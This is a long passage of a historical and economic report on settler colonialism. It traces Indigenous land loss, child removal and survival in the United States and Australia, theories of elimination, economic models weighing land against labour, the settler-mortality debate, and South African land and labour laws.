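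They then compared the two periods in two ways. They first counted each piece of land once, however many tribes had lived on it, and found that the area with a recognised tribal presence had fallen from about 7 million square kilometres to about 427,000, a loss of 93.9 per cent. When they instead added up every tribe's land, counting shared land once for each tribe, the loss was 98.9 per cent. About 42 per cent of the tribes no longer had any land that the federal government or a state recognised. The tribes that still had recognised land held, on average, 2.6 per cent of their former area.

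The lower figure, 93.9 per cent, is safer. County-sized units exaggerate how much land any single tribe held, and adding the tribes together compounds the error because it counts the average piece of land about eight times, sometimes for peoples who lived there in different periods. The lower figure is largely unaffected because native people did live almost everywhere. It may even be too low, since the present-day maps include statistical areas in Oklahoma where tribes own little of the land, and their total of 427,000 square kilometres is nearly twice what the federal government holds in trust for tribes and their members.

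Farrell and colleagues also found that tribes' present-day lands have nearly two more days a year above about 38°C than their historical lands, receive 23 per cent less rain and are 19 per cent less likely to lie over oil and gas. They are also lower and flatter, which ought to suit farming where there is enough water. Officials who sent tribes west could see that the land was dry, but most of them knew nothing about oil, so the finding about oil helps to measure what the tribes lost through removal but does little to explain why officials chose those places.

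### Confinement and reclassification at Coranderrk

In Victoria the government gathered many of the surviving Aboriginal people on a few stations. Coranderrk, about 60 km north-east of Melbourne, began in 1863, when Kulin people led by Simon Wonga and William Barak settled on a site they had chosen. The station grew to 4,850 acres, and its residents cleared the land, built houses and grew hops that won prizes in Melbourne.

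The Aboriginal residents of Coranderrk, a reserve in the colony of Victoria, didn't control it. Under a law of 1869, the colony's Board for the Protection of Aborigines could decide where Aboriginal people lived, what work they did and who looked after their children. From the mid-1870s the Board wanted to close the reserve and move everyone elsewhere. The residents petitioned, walked to Melbourne to see ministers and found white allies, and in 1881 they obtained a parliamentary inquiry. Three years later the government made the reserve permanent.

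The Aborigines Protection Act of 1886, commonly known as the Half-Caste Act, got round this victory by changing who counted as Aboriginal. People of mixed descent under about 35 generally had to leave the stations and support themselves, and the Board would phase out their rations. The Board wanted to save money and expected these people to merge into the white population. About 60 people had to leave Coranderrk, and some 15 able-bodied men remained to run the farm. The hop gardens declined, and in 1893 the government took back almost half the land, which it could now describe as underused. It closed the station in 1924 and moved most of the remaining residents to Lake Tyers, in the far east of the state, though a few old people refused to go.

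Coranderrk is a good reason to keep both confinement and expulsion on Wolfe's list, though they look like opposite policies. The Board used both on the same families, and Aboriginal people had less land after each. The Act also split families, since a man of 33 might have to leave while his older sister stayed.

### Dividing common land

The United States made the largest attempt to break up native land without moving its owners. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide reservations into private plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a family. The government opened the remaining land to settlers and held each plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it. From 1906 officials could end the trust early for owners they judged competent. Many of these owners soon lost their plots through debt, unpaid taxes or fraud.

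According to Wolfe, Indians held just over 155 million acres in 1881 and just over 52 million half a century later. The first figure predates the Dawes Act by six years, so allotment cannot account for the whole loss. Farrell and colleagues cite 90 million acres as the usual estimate of the land lost through allotment. Wolfe remarked that allotment transferred land faster than the cavalry had.

He also observed that the Indian population was at its lowest in the same period, and he didn't think this was a coincidence. The census figures only partly support him. The count was lowest in 1900, at about 237,000, after centuries of epidemics and war. Allotment left many people poor, and poverty causes deaths, but by 1930 the count had passed 330,000, even though tribes were still losing land.

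### Taking children

Boarding schools were the other half of the American programme. Officials who wanted to end tribal life thought children would be easier to change than adults. Schools such as Carlisle cut pupils' hair, gave them English names and punished them for speaking their own languages. From 1893 the government could withhold rations from parents who refused to send their children.

In 2021 Deb Haaland, a member of Laguna Pueblo and the first Native American to head the Interior Department, ordered an investigation of the schools that the department and its predecessors had supported. The investigators, who published reports in 2022 and 2024, identified 417 federal schools operating between 1819 and 1969, more than 18,000 pupils and at least 973 deaths. Later in 2024 the *Washington Post* searched a wider range of records and counted 3,104 deaths. Both death counts are minimums,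 partly because schools often sent sick children home to die.

Deaths are a poor measure of the schools' purpose, though, and nobody has a comparable figure for the languages and family ties that pupils lost. The schools also brought together children from dozens of nations and taught them a common language, and some pupils drew conclusions their teachers had not intended. Former Carlisle pupils were among the founders of the Society of American Indians in 1911, one of the first national organisations run by Native people.

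Australian governments placed Aboriginal children in institutions, foster homes and white families. In New South Wales, a 1915 law let the Aborigines Protection Board take a child without a court hearing if it thought this was for the child's moral or physical welfare. Many girls went into training as domestic servants. A national inquiry led by the former High Court judge Ronald Wilson and the Aboriginal lawyer Mick Dodson heard or read 535 Indigenous people's accounts of removal. Its 1997 report, *Bringing Them Home*, concluded that authorities had forcibly removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from about 1910 to 1970.

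The range is wide because record-keeping was poor and practice differed between states. In a 1994 government survey, about one in ten Indigenous adults aged 25 or over said they had been taken from their families. The federal government later relied on the lower proportion to argue that there had never been a stolen "generation". Even so, removing a tenth of a people's children is a large intervention.

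The inquiry called the policy of removing Aboriginal children genocidal because the Genocide Convention lists the forcible transfer of children among its prohibited acts. Wolfe thought the clause on preventing births applied too, since children raised as white would have children of their own outside the group. The clause on transferring children fits much better. Under either clause, a court would have to find an intent to destroy the group. That is easier to show for officials who wrote of making Aboriginal people disappear than for those who believed that a particular child was in danger.

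### Why one method replaced another

Wolfe thought removal was always a temporary solution because settlers kept catching up with the people they had removed. Governments then cut pieces out of the new reservations, granted the same land to different tribes or moved people again. These removals ended when the frontier moving west met the one moving east from the Pacific. Congress stopped making treaties with Indian nations in 1871 and turned to schools, allotment and, in 1924, citizenship for all Native Americans. Wolfe argued that once removal is impossible, a settler society that still wants to eliminate native people can only kill or absorb them.

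In Australia, the method of elimination changed from killing to reclassification as each region filled with settlers, much as Wolfe would expect. Settlers had filled Victoria by the 1880s, while pastoralists were still taking land in the north. The last massacres on the Newcastle map took place more than forty years after Victoria had turned to reclassification. If a change in public morals had ended the killing, it should have ended at about the same time throughout the country.

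Cost also mattered. Carl Schurz, who ran the US Interior Department from 1877 to 1881, estimated that killing one Indian in war cost nearly a million dollars, while eight years of schooling cost $1,200. The Victorian Board hoped to save on rations. Wolfe added an ideological reason, since settler societies like to present themselves as egalitarian and can point to native "advancement" as proof.

Running out of land explains the later changes less well. The United States abandoned allotment in 1934, when tribes still had some 50 million acres to lose, and began to support tribal governments instead. In the 1950s Congress reversed course and ended its relationship with more than a hundred tribes and bands, a policy known as termination, which President Nixon rejected in 1970. The supply of land hardly changed over those decades, but politics did, including the strength of Native campaigns.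 Wolfe wrote that the 1934 law admitted tribes to the American system only if they rewrote their constitutions to suit it. This describes the law's conditions fairly but doesn't explain why Congress stopped breaking up the land.

### How far "transfer" stretches

In *Settler Colonialism* (2010), Lorenzo Veracini greatly extended the list of methods, to 26 kinds of "transfer" labelled A to Z. They begin with killing and deportation, but also include transfer by accounting, in which officials define native people out of the statistics, and perception transfer, in which settlers fail to register native people who are in front of them.

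The Act of 1886 was an example of transfer by accounting. An example of perception transfer comes from a study by the historian Jean O'Brien, which J. Kēhaulani Kauanui describes in *A Structure, Not an Event*. O'Brien read more than six hundred local histories from southern New England and found that their writers repeatedly claimed, often with regret, that the Indians had died out, while Indians were living in the same towns. They did this by treating anyone of mixed ancestry, or anyone who had adapted to modern life, as no longer truly Indian, which also helped to dismiss Indian claims to land.

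Veracini's concept of diplomatic transfer is harder to accept. Here settlers recognise a native territory as self-governing and so place its people outside settler society. Governments have sometimes done this to get rid of people, as South Africa did when it declared some of its Black homelands independent. But many Indigenous peoples have also demanded self-government. If both forced assimilation and self-government count as removing native people, then no policy a settler government could adopt would count as ending their removal.

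### Peoples who are still there

In the 2020 US census, 9.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, 3.7 million of them with no other race. Births account for only part of the growth since 1900. The 2020 total was 87 per cent higher than in 2010, largely because the Census Bureau changed how it asked about race and processed the answers, and because more people reported Native ancestry. Tribal rolls have stricter criteria than the census, but the Navajo Nation alone has about 400,000 members.

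The US federal government holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and their members, a little more than tribes had left in the 1930s, and Alaska Native corporations own roughly another 44 million. More than 570 federally recognised tribes have their own governments, many with courts and police. But Congress can override these governments, and they cannot prosecute non-Native people for most crimes.

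The 2021 Australian census counted 812,728 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, 3.2 per cent of the population and a quarter more than in 2016. More than half of that increase came from changes in who identified as Indigenous and in how the census reached people. About 66,000 lived in Victoria, where the 1853 colonial count had found about 1,900.

Australian land law has changed even more. Aboriginal people had legal title to almost none of the country in the early 1960s, but some form of Indigenous ownership or native title now covers about half of it, mostly in the north and the centre. Much of this is non-exclusive native title, which may let people hunt or hold ceremonies on a cattle station but doesn't let them stop the grazing.

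Aboriginal Australians have gained much less political power than land. They have no equivalent of American tribal governments, and in October 2023 about 60 per cent of Australian voters rejected a proposal for a national Indigenous advisory body. In 2025 Victoria passed the country's first treaty law, which set up a permanent elected Aboriginal body with limited powers.

Kauanui, a Native Hawaiian scholar, called this survival "enduring indigeneity" and gave the phrase two meanings. Indigenous peoples endure in that they exist, resist and persist. Settler colonialism also "endures" them, in the older sense of holding out against something it has not managed to end. Kauanui accepts Wolfe's theory but warns that scholars who study only the settlers can eliminate native people again by leaving them out of the history. For example, a writer could illustrate Wolfe's structure with the expulsion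 of the Lenape, whose homeland included Manhattan, and never mention that Lenape governments exist today in Oklahoma and Wisconsin, or that other Lenape communities still live in the old territory.

### Aims and outcomes

*The Janus faces of indigenous politics* recounts how the Australian historian Tim Rowse held up a recent collection from Arena Journal at a 2013 conference and accused its publisher of forcing varied Indigenous histories into Wolfe's single story. In *Indigenous heterogeneity*, Rowse argued that historians who treat elimination as the endpoint of Australian history find it harder to describe the many ways of being Indigenous that have developed during that history. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people disagree among themselves about their past and about what Australia offers them, and he wanted historians to be curious about those disagreements. Writing as an Indigenous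 historian in *First Nations Scholars, Settler Colonial Studies, and Indigenous History*, Konishi (2019) described how newer work has moved past the logic of elimination to subtler accounts of Indigenous resistance.

Both criticisms point to the gap between what settlers wanted and what they achieved, which a history of their intentions alone would miss. Victoria's Board expected the people it expelled from the stations to disappear into the white population. But some crossed the Murray to Cummeragunja, a reserve in New South Wales, and people from Cummeragunja led Aboriginal politics in Melbourne in the 1930s.

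Rowse's criticisms that the theory is too rigid and too flexible are compatible, although defenders of the field have replied that he cannot make both. The theory is flexible because many different policies can count as elimination, and rigid because it treats them all as leading to the same outcome.

The better defence is that elimination concerns peoples as political bodies rather than the number of individuals. In an interview for The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism*, Wolfe described assimilation as a way of getting rid of native people by converting them into settlers. He also often pointed out that the *genos* in "genocide" means a group whose membership continues over time, unlike the passengers on a bus. On this view, elimination would be complete once the last tribal government had closed, even if millions of people still identified as native on the census. The figures for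 allotment show why the distinction is useful, since a count of people would have missed the damage.

But if political bodies are what matters, as this defence holds, the theory has to explain why Indigenous peoples in both countries have gained recognised authority or land since the 1970s. A defender of the theory can say that the tendency to eliminate has weakened, in which case politics can change the structure and we need to know how. Or they can follow Veracini and call self-government a form of transfer, which brings back the difficulty that <i>McGirt</i> raised.

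It also leaves out people who belong to no recognised community but still consider themselves native. Most Native Americans live outside reservations, and many have never enrolled in a tribe. Anyone who treats them as eliminated agrees with the officials who drew up the rules of 1886. Wolfe would have disliked that conclusion, because he criticised settlers for recognising only native people who matched a romantic stereotype.

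A people's political survival also depends on how many of its members are alive. Congress terminated the tribal status of the Menominee of Wisconsin, a process completed in 1961, and their reservation became a county. The new county was poor, and its managers began selling lakeside lots to outsiders. Menominee activists, including Ada Deer, campaigned against the sales and for the return of their legal status, and Congress restored the tribe in 1973. The Menominee could rebuild their government because several thousand of them were still alive and most still lived near one another. Frontier killing often left nobody able to do the same, so a theory that groups massacre with termination should distinguish the losses people can reverse from those they can't.

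## When land is worth more than labour: the economics of the choice

Colonisers who remove people spend money, sometimes lose lives, and give up the work those people would have done. Whether they gain depends on how much the land is worth compared with that work. Economists have written about this comparison for nearly two centuries, though at first they were writing about English workers.

### Mr Peel's servants

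Thomas Peel landed at the new British colony of Swan River, in Western Australia, in December 1829. He had arranged for a few hundred labourers and their families to come out and work a large land grant, but most of them soon left him. Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English promoter of colonies, used Peel as a cautionary tale in *England and America* (1833), describing a man with £50,000 of capital who had nobody to make his bed or fetch him water from the river. He blamed the low price of land in the colony, because labourers who could easily get their own farms had no reason to work on Peel's.

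Edward Gibbon Wakefield wanted colonial governments to charge a "sufficient price" for land, high enough that new arrivals would have to work for wages for several years before they could buy a farm. The proceeds would pay the passage of more labourers to replace those who had bought farms. South Australia, founded in 1836, tried a version of this.

Karl Marx ended the first volume of *Capital* (1867) with Wakefield's plan because he thought Wakefield had accidentally explained how capitalism worked in England. Peel had shipped everything else he needed, but he had not reproduced the conditions that made English labourers work for somebody else, chiefly their lack of land. Marx also raised the number of Peel's workers to 3,000, several times the real figure.

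Wakefield's reasoning may be right, but Peel is not the best evidence for it, because his failure had other causes too. He arrived too late to claim the site the government had reserved for him, and he ran short of food and money while dozens of his people died of scurvy and dysentery. Many others left because he couldn't feed or pay them.

Neither Wakefield nor Marx paid much attention to the people already living on this free land, and Marx confined his discussion to "virgin soil". Peel's grant lay in the country of the Binjareb Noongar. The land cost settlers little because the government granted it without buying it from the Noongar. In October 1834 Peel rode with Governor James Stirling and about two dozen other men to attack a Binjareb camp at Pinjarra. Stirling reported about 15 dead, and other accounts suggest several times as many.

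### Why free land can lead to slavery

Evsey Domar, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned Wakefield's observation into a general hypothesis in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), a working paper published a year later. He started with Russia. From the late fifteenth century Moscow fought long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars. It couldn't pay for its army out of taxes, so it gave servicemen land and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But Russian conquests along the Volga opened up better soil, and large numbers of peasants moved there to escape taxes and violence. This left the servicemen without enough people to work their land, and richer lords outbid them for the peasants who remained. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to leave, and by the middle of the seventeenth century they were serfs.

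Suppose a family can grow 100 bushels of grain a year on free land. To hire the family, a landlord must offer it about 100 bushels, which leaves him with nothing. Even if the government gives all the land to landlords, they will bid against each other for workers until wages are nearly as high as before. The landlord profits only if the family can't leave. If the family can survive on 40 bushels and guarding it takes another 20, he keeps the remaining 40.

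Domar concluded that free land, free workers and a class of landowners who don't work cannot all exist together, though any two can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers but few people who lived off rents. Russia had plenty of land and a landowning class, so the peasants lost their freedom. In western Europe around 1300, landowners could live off increasingly free peasants because the population had grown and land was scarce. Wakefield's "sufficient price" was a way of making land scarce by decree.

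Domar thought that free land would produce slavery only if a government also wanted a landowning class and was strong enough to stop workers from leaving. He treated politics as external to his model and admitted that this seriously weakened its predictions. A fall in population, for example, makes workers more valuable, which raises their wages if they are free but also gives landowners a stronger reason to take away their freedom.

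After the Black Death reached western Europe in the 1340s, land per worker rose sharply, but serfdom in England continued to decline. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* cites several economic historians who regard this as evidence against Domar's hypothesis, since peasants could leave for vacant farms elsewhere. Domar had raised the problem himself, and suggested that landowners never agreed to restrict movement because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. This is plausible, but it means that his hypothesis works only where we already know what the government will do. It does better when politics stays the same. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie compared over 11,000 villages in eighteenth-century Bohemia, where lords had similar legal powers throughout, and found that lords generally extracted more forced labour where land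 was more plentiful relative to workers.

Domar thought the American South fitted his hypothesis almost too well. The region had "empty fertile land" in a warm climate, and planters needed people to work it. But much of this land was empty only because the government had removed the Cherokee, the Choctaw and other nations, a step that Domar's model leaves out.

His account of how slavery can end is also relevant to colonies. If a population keeps growing without technical progress, wages fall until a free labourer costs little more than a slave. Owning people then becomes pointless, and landowners can live off rent. In medieval Europe this helped to free the serfs, because landlords still needed farmers and had only the local people to employ. In a colony that attracts immigrants, landowners can employ them instead of native people. Low wages make land more valuable to own than people, and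 native people are occupying that land.

In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, Conning turned Domar's hypothesis into a formal model that also includes the initial distribution of land rights. That distribution matters in a colony because people who lose their land may have to work for whoever takes it. A government can therefore create a workforce by taking people's land, without enslaving anyone.

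### Keeping people or taking their land

A simple model, invented for this report and not taken from any of these writers, compares the two choices. A coloniser must decide what to do about one person living on a piece of land. Keeping that person as a worker yields *v* − *u*, where *v* is the value of the work and *u* is what the coloniser spends on wages and control. Removing the person and taking the land yields *R* − *K*, where *R* is the value of the land without its occupant and *K* is the cost of removal. The coloniser chooses whichever gain is larger, and does nothing if neither is positive.

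| Situation | *v* | *u* | *R* | *K* | Gain from keeping | Gain from removal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work is valuable | 100 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 30 | Exploitation |
| The land rises in value | 100 | 60 | 75 | 20 | 40 | 55 | Replacement |
| A substitute for the work appears | 50 | 60 | 50 | 20 | −10 | 30 | Replacement |
| Neither is worth much | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20 | −10 | −10 | Neglect |

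When the land rises in value, the person's work still earns the coloniser 40, but removing the person now earns more. Wolfe thought that colonisers' need for people's labour gave those people some protection. In this model, it protects them only if their work is worth more to the coloniser than the land. Comparative advantage is limited in the same way, since it may guarantee that people have something to trade, but not that it is worth more than the land they occupy.

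The cost of keeping workers matters as much as their productivity. If they can leave for free land, as Wakefield believed Peel's workers had done, *u* rises towards 100 and the coloniser gains almost nothing by employing them. Removal then becomes more profitable in the first case, even though the value of the work and the land hasn't changed. A successful strike has a similar effect. In the first case, workers can win a raise of up to 10 before the coloniser would do better without them, so the value of their land limits how much they can safely demand.

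The model also helps explain the contrast between Java and Victoria. Wet rice fields in Java needed skilled farmers to maintain the terraces and water channels, and the Dutch had no large supply of their own farmers to replace them. Without the Javanese, the land would have earned the Dutch treasury very little. In Victoria, a few shepherds could produce wool from thousands of acres, so the land was worth more to settlers without its owners. Immigration affects both sides of the comparison, because immigrants can do the work that native people did and also want land for themselves.

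Neglect lasts only while the land is worth little to outsiders. In 1964, some Martu families in Australia's Western Desert had never met a white person. Patrol officers went looking for them that year because the Woomera test range planned to fire a rocket over their country, and took about 20 women and children to a mission. The government had found a use for the desert as a place where debris could fall, though the land was no better for farming or grazing than before.

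The model leaves out law, morality and resistance. In Fiji, British governors stopped most land sales even though planters wanted to buy more. Some missionaries and officials opposed removal as wrong, and some settlers paid more to avoid employing native people, as Zionist organisations urged Jewish employers to do. One could count native resistance as a higher *K*, or as a higher *u* when people sabotage the work or run away. But the person in the model makes no decisions, whereas native nations chose when to fight and whom to ally with, and so changed the costs the colonisers faced.

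A coloniser can sometimes get most of both the land and the labour, a possibility the model also leaves out. Suppose that, in the first case, a government takes four-fifths of the land, worth 40, and moves the person onto the remaining fifth at the usual removal cost of 20. If the person still has to work for the settlers, the total gain is 60, more than from either keeping or removing the person. That fifth may be too small to live on, which pushes the person into paid work. Governments in southern Africa used labour reserves of this kind.

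Finally, the model has only one coloniser, who receives every gain and pays every cost. In practice, a planter, a would-be farmer and a finance minister in London wanted different things. In the first case, if taxpayers pay the whole cost of removal, a settler who wants the land gains 50 from removing the worker but only 40 from keeping him. The settler will then press for removal, even though exploitation would be better for the colony as a whole.

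### Who pays for the fighting

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) asks why the United States government bought Indian land in some periods and fought for it in others. It adapts the economic theory of lawsuits, in which both sides can usually save money by settling because going to court is expensive. War is expensive too, so if both sides expect the same winner, they can agree in advance on roughly the result a war would produce and share the savings. War, rather than trade, therefore needs explaining.

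Both sides can prefer a land sale to war even when the price is unfair. Suppose a piece of land is worth 50 to settlers and 30 to the nation living there, a war would cost each side 10, and everyone expects the settlers to win. The settlers would gain 40 by fighting, so they will pay up to 10 to avoid it. The native nation would lose both the land and another 10 in a war, so it does better to accept almost any offer. If they agree on a price of 5, they avoid war, but the nation receives only a sixth of what the land is worth to it.

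In *The elasticity of force*, a Montana State University thesis, Wood (1992) found evidence of such pressure in the treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid. The Independent Institute repeats a figure of some $800 million for the total paid for Indian land by the twentieth century, which would be a little over 40 cents an acre if spread over the contiguous United States. Federal law also barred Indian nations from selling to other buyers, which would have kept prices low even without the threat of war.

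Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles in each decade. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the mainly peaceful period at about 1830. Either way, the mainly peaceful period came first, so violence did not simply begin with contact and fade as the two sides got to know each other.

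Their main explanation is the growth of a standing army, which Reason dates from the war with Mexico in the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted Indian land often had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, which gave them a reason to prefer buying it. A permanent army moved much of the cost to taxpayers elsewhere. It also created officers and officials with an interest in war, "whose career and budgets were advanced by fighting wars", as Anderson puts it in a passage quoted by Birzer (2017) in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*. Anderson added that better communications allowed the army to coordinate its attacks.

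The American Conservative adds that nations on the Plains followed the bison over large areas and found it harder to enforce boundaries, so a buyer could not always tell whose land was for sale. The magazine also quotes General William Sherman, who in 1866 could not see how anyone could make "a decent excuse for an Indian war". It presents him as looking for a war, but he might equally have meant that he saw no need for one.

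Counts of treaties and battles are a crude measure of peace. The disputed Cherokee treaty of 1835 presumably counts as trade, although it led to the Trail of Tears. A treaty could also end a war, as one did for the Lakota in 1868. And Congress stopped making treaties with Indian nations in 1871, so battles were bound to outnumber treaties from then on, regardless of what the army wanted.

The army's growth is also hard to separate from the gold rushes, the railways and a much larger settler population, which all raised the value of western land in the same decades. By the 1840s, regular soldiers had already helped to expel the Cherokee and had fought a long war against the Seminole in Florida, so the army's size is a better explanation than its existence.

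The argument about who pays is stronger than the argument about standing armies. In the 1850s California sent volunteer companies against Indian communities and sold bonds to pay them, and Congress later reimbursed the state for much of the expense. The volunteers were not career officers with departments to protect, but they too could attack at others' expense, and they killed large numbers of native Californians. In the small model, settlers will choose removal more often when they receive *R* and others pay *K*, whatever kind of force does the removing.

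### Where Europeans could survive

Land is worth little to settlers if they die soon after arriving. In 1792 and 1793, 72 per cent of the Sierra Leone Company's European settlers died within a year. A British committee considered sending convicts to an island in the Gambia River but decided that the death rate would be too high even for convicts, and the government chose Australia instead. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) uses differences in settler death rates to study why some former colonies are now much richer than others.

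Acemoglu and his colleagues argued that Europeans who settled in large numbers demanded secure property and limits on government, and that these institutions lasted. Where disease kept settlers away, the colonisers more often built "extractive" states, such as the Belgian Congo, to transfer wealth to Europe. Their distinction resembles the one between settler and exploitation colonies, but they wanted to know how it affected incomes today.

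Comparing property rights and income can't answer that, because rich countries can also afford better courts. The economists needed an "instrumental variable", something that had influenced institutions but had no other effect on present-day income. They chose the death rates European settlers could have expected. Malaria and yellow fever caused most European deaths in the tropics, but adults who had grown up there usually had some immunity. Among British soldiers in Bengal and Madras, between 70 and 170 in every 1,000 died each year, compared with 11 to 13 in every 1,000 of the local soldiers serving with them.

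Few records of settlers' deaths existed, so Acemoglu and colleagues relied mainly on the historian Philip Curtin's figures for deaths among nineteenth-century soldiers, and estimated Latin American rates from the deaths of Catholic bishops. Their main sample covers 64 former colonies. In 1900, people of European descent made up on average 32 per cent of the population in the healthiest quarter of these colonies and 0.5 per cent in the deadliest quarter.

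The first stage of the calculation uses the old death rates to predict how well each country protected property from government seizure between 1985 and 1995, on a scale from 0 to 10. Death rates alone account for 27 per cent of the variation in these scores. The second stage compares income only with the part of the score that the death rates predict, which should remove the effect of wealth on institutions. The main estimate is 0.94, with a standard error of 0.16. Because the economists measured income in logarithms, one more point of protection multiplies income per person by about 2.6. They calculated that if Nigeria had institutions as good as Chile's, its income could eventually rise as much as sevenfold.

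Albouy (2012), in a comment published under the same title, argued that the death rates were too unreliable to support this. Only 28 of the 64 countries had figures from within their own borders. For the others, Acemoglu and his colleagues used rates from places they thought had similar diseases. They assigned Angola and Uganda, for example, the death rate of French troops in western Mali. For 16 Latin American countries, they used death rates based on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the rates of French soldiers fighting in Mexico.

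David Albouy's other main objection was that the figures mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who died of disease more often because they had worse food, water and shelter. The data gave Indonesia a death rate of 170 per 1,000 and neighbouring Malaysia 17.7, but Curtin had attributed the difference to the troops in Indonesia being at war. Campaign rates were used more often for countries that are now poor, which made the theory look better supported than it was. For a few African countries, the rates were those of labourers whom colonial employers had forced to move, and were the highest on record rather than the average.

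When Albouy dropped the borrowed mortality rates and adjusted for campaigns and labourers, the estimated effect of mortality on property protection shrank from −0.61 to −0.35, with a standard error of 0.22. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. With such a weak first stage, the second-stage estimate of how institutions affect income is also unreliable.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied in the same issue that Albouy had discarded almost 60 per cent of their sample despite plenty of other evidence about where Europeans died. They said that soldiers on most of these campaigns marched and camped much as they did at other times, and that Albouy had misclassified at least ten cases. They also proposed capping every death rate at 250 per 1,000, since few people would move to a place where a quarter of them would die in a year, and an even higher rate would hardly affect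 their decision. They found that their results held even in Albouy's sample of 28 countries if they applied the cap or left out Gambia, an extreme case.

The cap makes sense as a description of what settlers feared. But Albouy pointed out that it removes much of the variation within Africa, so the results depend more on comparisons elsewhere, such as the one between the United States and Argentina, where he thought the data exaggerated the difference. He was right about the borrowed rates, and the estimate of 0.94 deserves much less confidence than its standard error suggests. The dispute continued after the three economists won the Nobel prize in economics in October 2024. *Controversy over recently honored claims (2024)*, a blog post from the same week, relayed a colleague's report that many economists still had doubts about the data. The broader observation that Europeans rarely settled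 in large numbers where they expected to die doesn't depend on the exact rate for Mali.

### What the study can't tell us about native people

The study of settler mortality has no variable for what happened to native people, such as how many died or how much land they kept. Its income figures are averages for everyone who lives in a country now, and in Australia or the United States most of those people are the descendants of settlers and later immigrants. A country that replaced nearly all of its native population could therefore appear in the study only as an economic success.

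The measure of property rights is similarly incomplete. It rates the risk that a government will seize foreign investments. Australia scored well, even though its law did not recognise native title for most of the decade that the ratings cover. Much of the property that settlers' institutions recognised and protected was land that native people had lost.

The study also can't separate the effect of Europeans' survival from the effect of the weakness or absence of people who could keep them out. Australia, New Zealand and temperate North America were healthy for Europeans, but diseases new to these regions killed many native people. Acemoglu and his colleagues noted that many tropical areas had been richer and more densely populated in 1500 than the temperate places where Europeans later settled. In the small model, such areas offered more workers and were harder to empty, so colonisers might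 have chosen exploitation even without malaria.

Algeria is a useful test because Europeans could live there. The study assigns it a death rate of 78.2 per 1,000, but that figure comes from the French conquest, and Curtin found that the rate soon fell to about the level of the Mediterranean islands. Even so, European settlers never became a majority.

The Caribbean had the opposite combination. Death rates were high, but many Europeans went because the sugar islands offered very high incomes. Disease that kept European farmers away did not protect the native population, because colonisers could bring in other people to do the work. Forced labour, violence and disease had killed most of the people of the larger islands within a few decades of Spanish conquest, and planters later filled the region with enslaved Africans.

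## Settler colonies that depended on native labour

Europeans remained a minority throughout their 130 years in Algeria. In most African settler colonies, as in much of Spanish America, settlers owned the best land and ran the government while native people did most of the work. These colonies are a hard test for Wolfe's theory because the settlers wanted both the land and native labour.

### Land and labour in South Africa

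South Africa's settlers displaced some native peoples almost completely and others only in part. Beinart and Dubow, in *The historiography of segregation and apartheid*, attribute the difference largely to population size and disease. The Khoikhoi herders and San hunters near the Cape lived in small, scattered groups and suffered badly from smallpox. Settler militias also reported killing about 2,500 San between 1786 and 1795 and capturing some 650, many of them children whom farmers put to work. The African peoples farther east were far more numerous, had already met many of the settlers' diseases, and had a more reliable food supply because they grew crops as well as keeping cattle. Settlers finished conquering them in the 1890s but could not replace them. When four British colonies formed the Union of South Africa in 1910, just over a fifth of its population was white.

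By then the country's economy depended on mining. The gold around Johannesburg lay deep underground in poor ore and sold at a fixed world price, so the companies could not pass on higher costs. They employed roughly 200,000 Africans and had strong reasons to keep wages low.

Many African families did not need those wages, because they could sell grain, wool and cattle to the growing towns. When the mines tried to cut African pay after the South African War of 1899 to 1902, too few men came to work. The government then let the mines import some 63,000 Chinese workers on fixed contracts, and sent these workers home by 1910. According to a passage quoted by Schayegh, the authorities later extended many of the restrictions on the Chinese workers to about 263,000 African miners from outside the country.

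Taxes were one way to make families need cash. Natal taxed African huts from 1849, and in 1905 it added a poll tax of £1 on men who did not pay the hut tax. An uprising followed in 1906, and troops killed at least 3,000 Africans. The colony wanted the revenue as well as the workers, since African taxpayers supplied much of its budget. A family that could pay a tax by selling a cow did not have to send anyone to the mines, so the effect of taxes on the labour supply depended on how much land people had left.

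The Glen Grey Act of 1894 dealt with land and labour together. Cecil Rhodes, a mining magnate and prime minister of the Cape Colony, introduced it for one crowded district in the eastern Cape and hoped to extend it widely. It divided common land into family plots of about eight acres. Nobody could hold more than one plot, the owner could not sell without official permission, and the eldest son inherited, so younger sons would have to look elsewhere for a living. The Act also imposed a tax of ten shillings a year on most men unless they had worked outside the district for three months. Rhodes told parliament that this would teach Africans the dignity of labour. Officials found the tax hard to collect, and the Cape repealed it in 1905. The rule of one man, one plot lasted much longer and spread to other districts.

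The American Dawes Act, passed seven years earlier, also broke up common land, but it eventually let the owners sell their plots, which suited a government that wanted Indians to give up their land. The restrictions at Glen Grey kept the plots small and in African hands. This suited Rhodes's government, which wanted families to stay on a little land and send their sons out to work.

The Natives Land Act of 1913 applied this approach to most of South Africa. It listed reserves for Africans, who made up two-thirds of the population, on about 7 per cent of the country's land and stopped them from buying or renting land elsewhere. A 1936 law raised the reserves' eventual share to about 13 per cent. The 1913 Act hit sharecroppers in the Orange Free State especially hard. These families had used their own ploughs and oxen to farm white-owned land for half the crop. Now they had to become the landowner's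 servants or leave. The journalist Sol Plaatje, who travelled through the province that winter, met an evicted family whose baby had died on the road. They had no right to bury the child on any of the farms they passed, so they dug a grave secretly at night.

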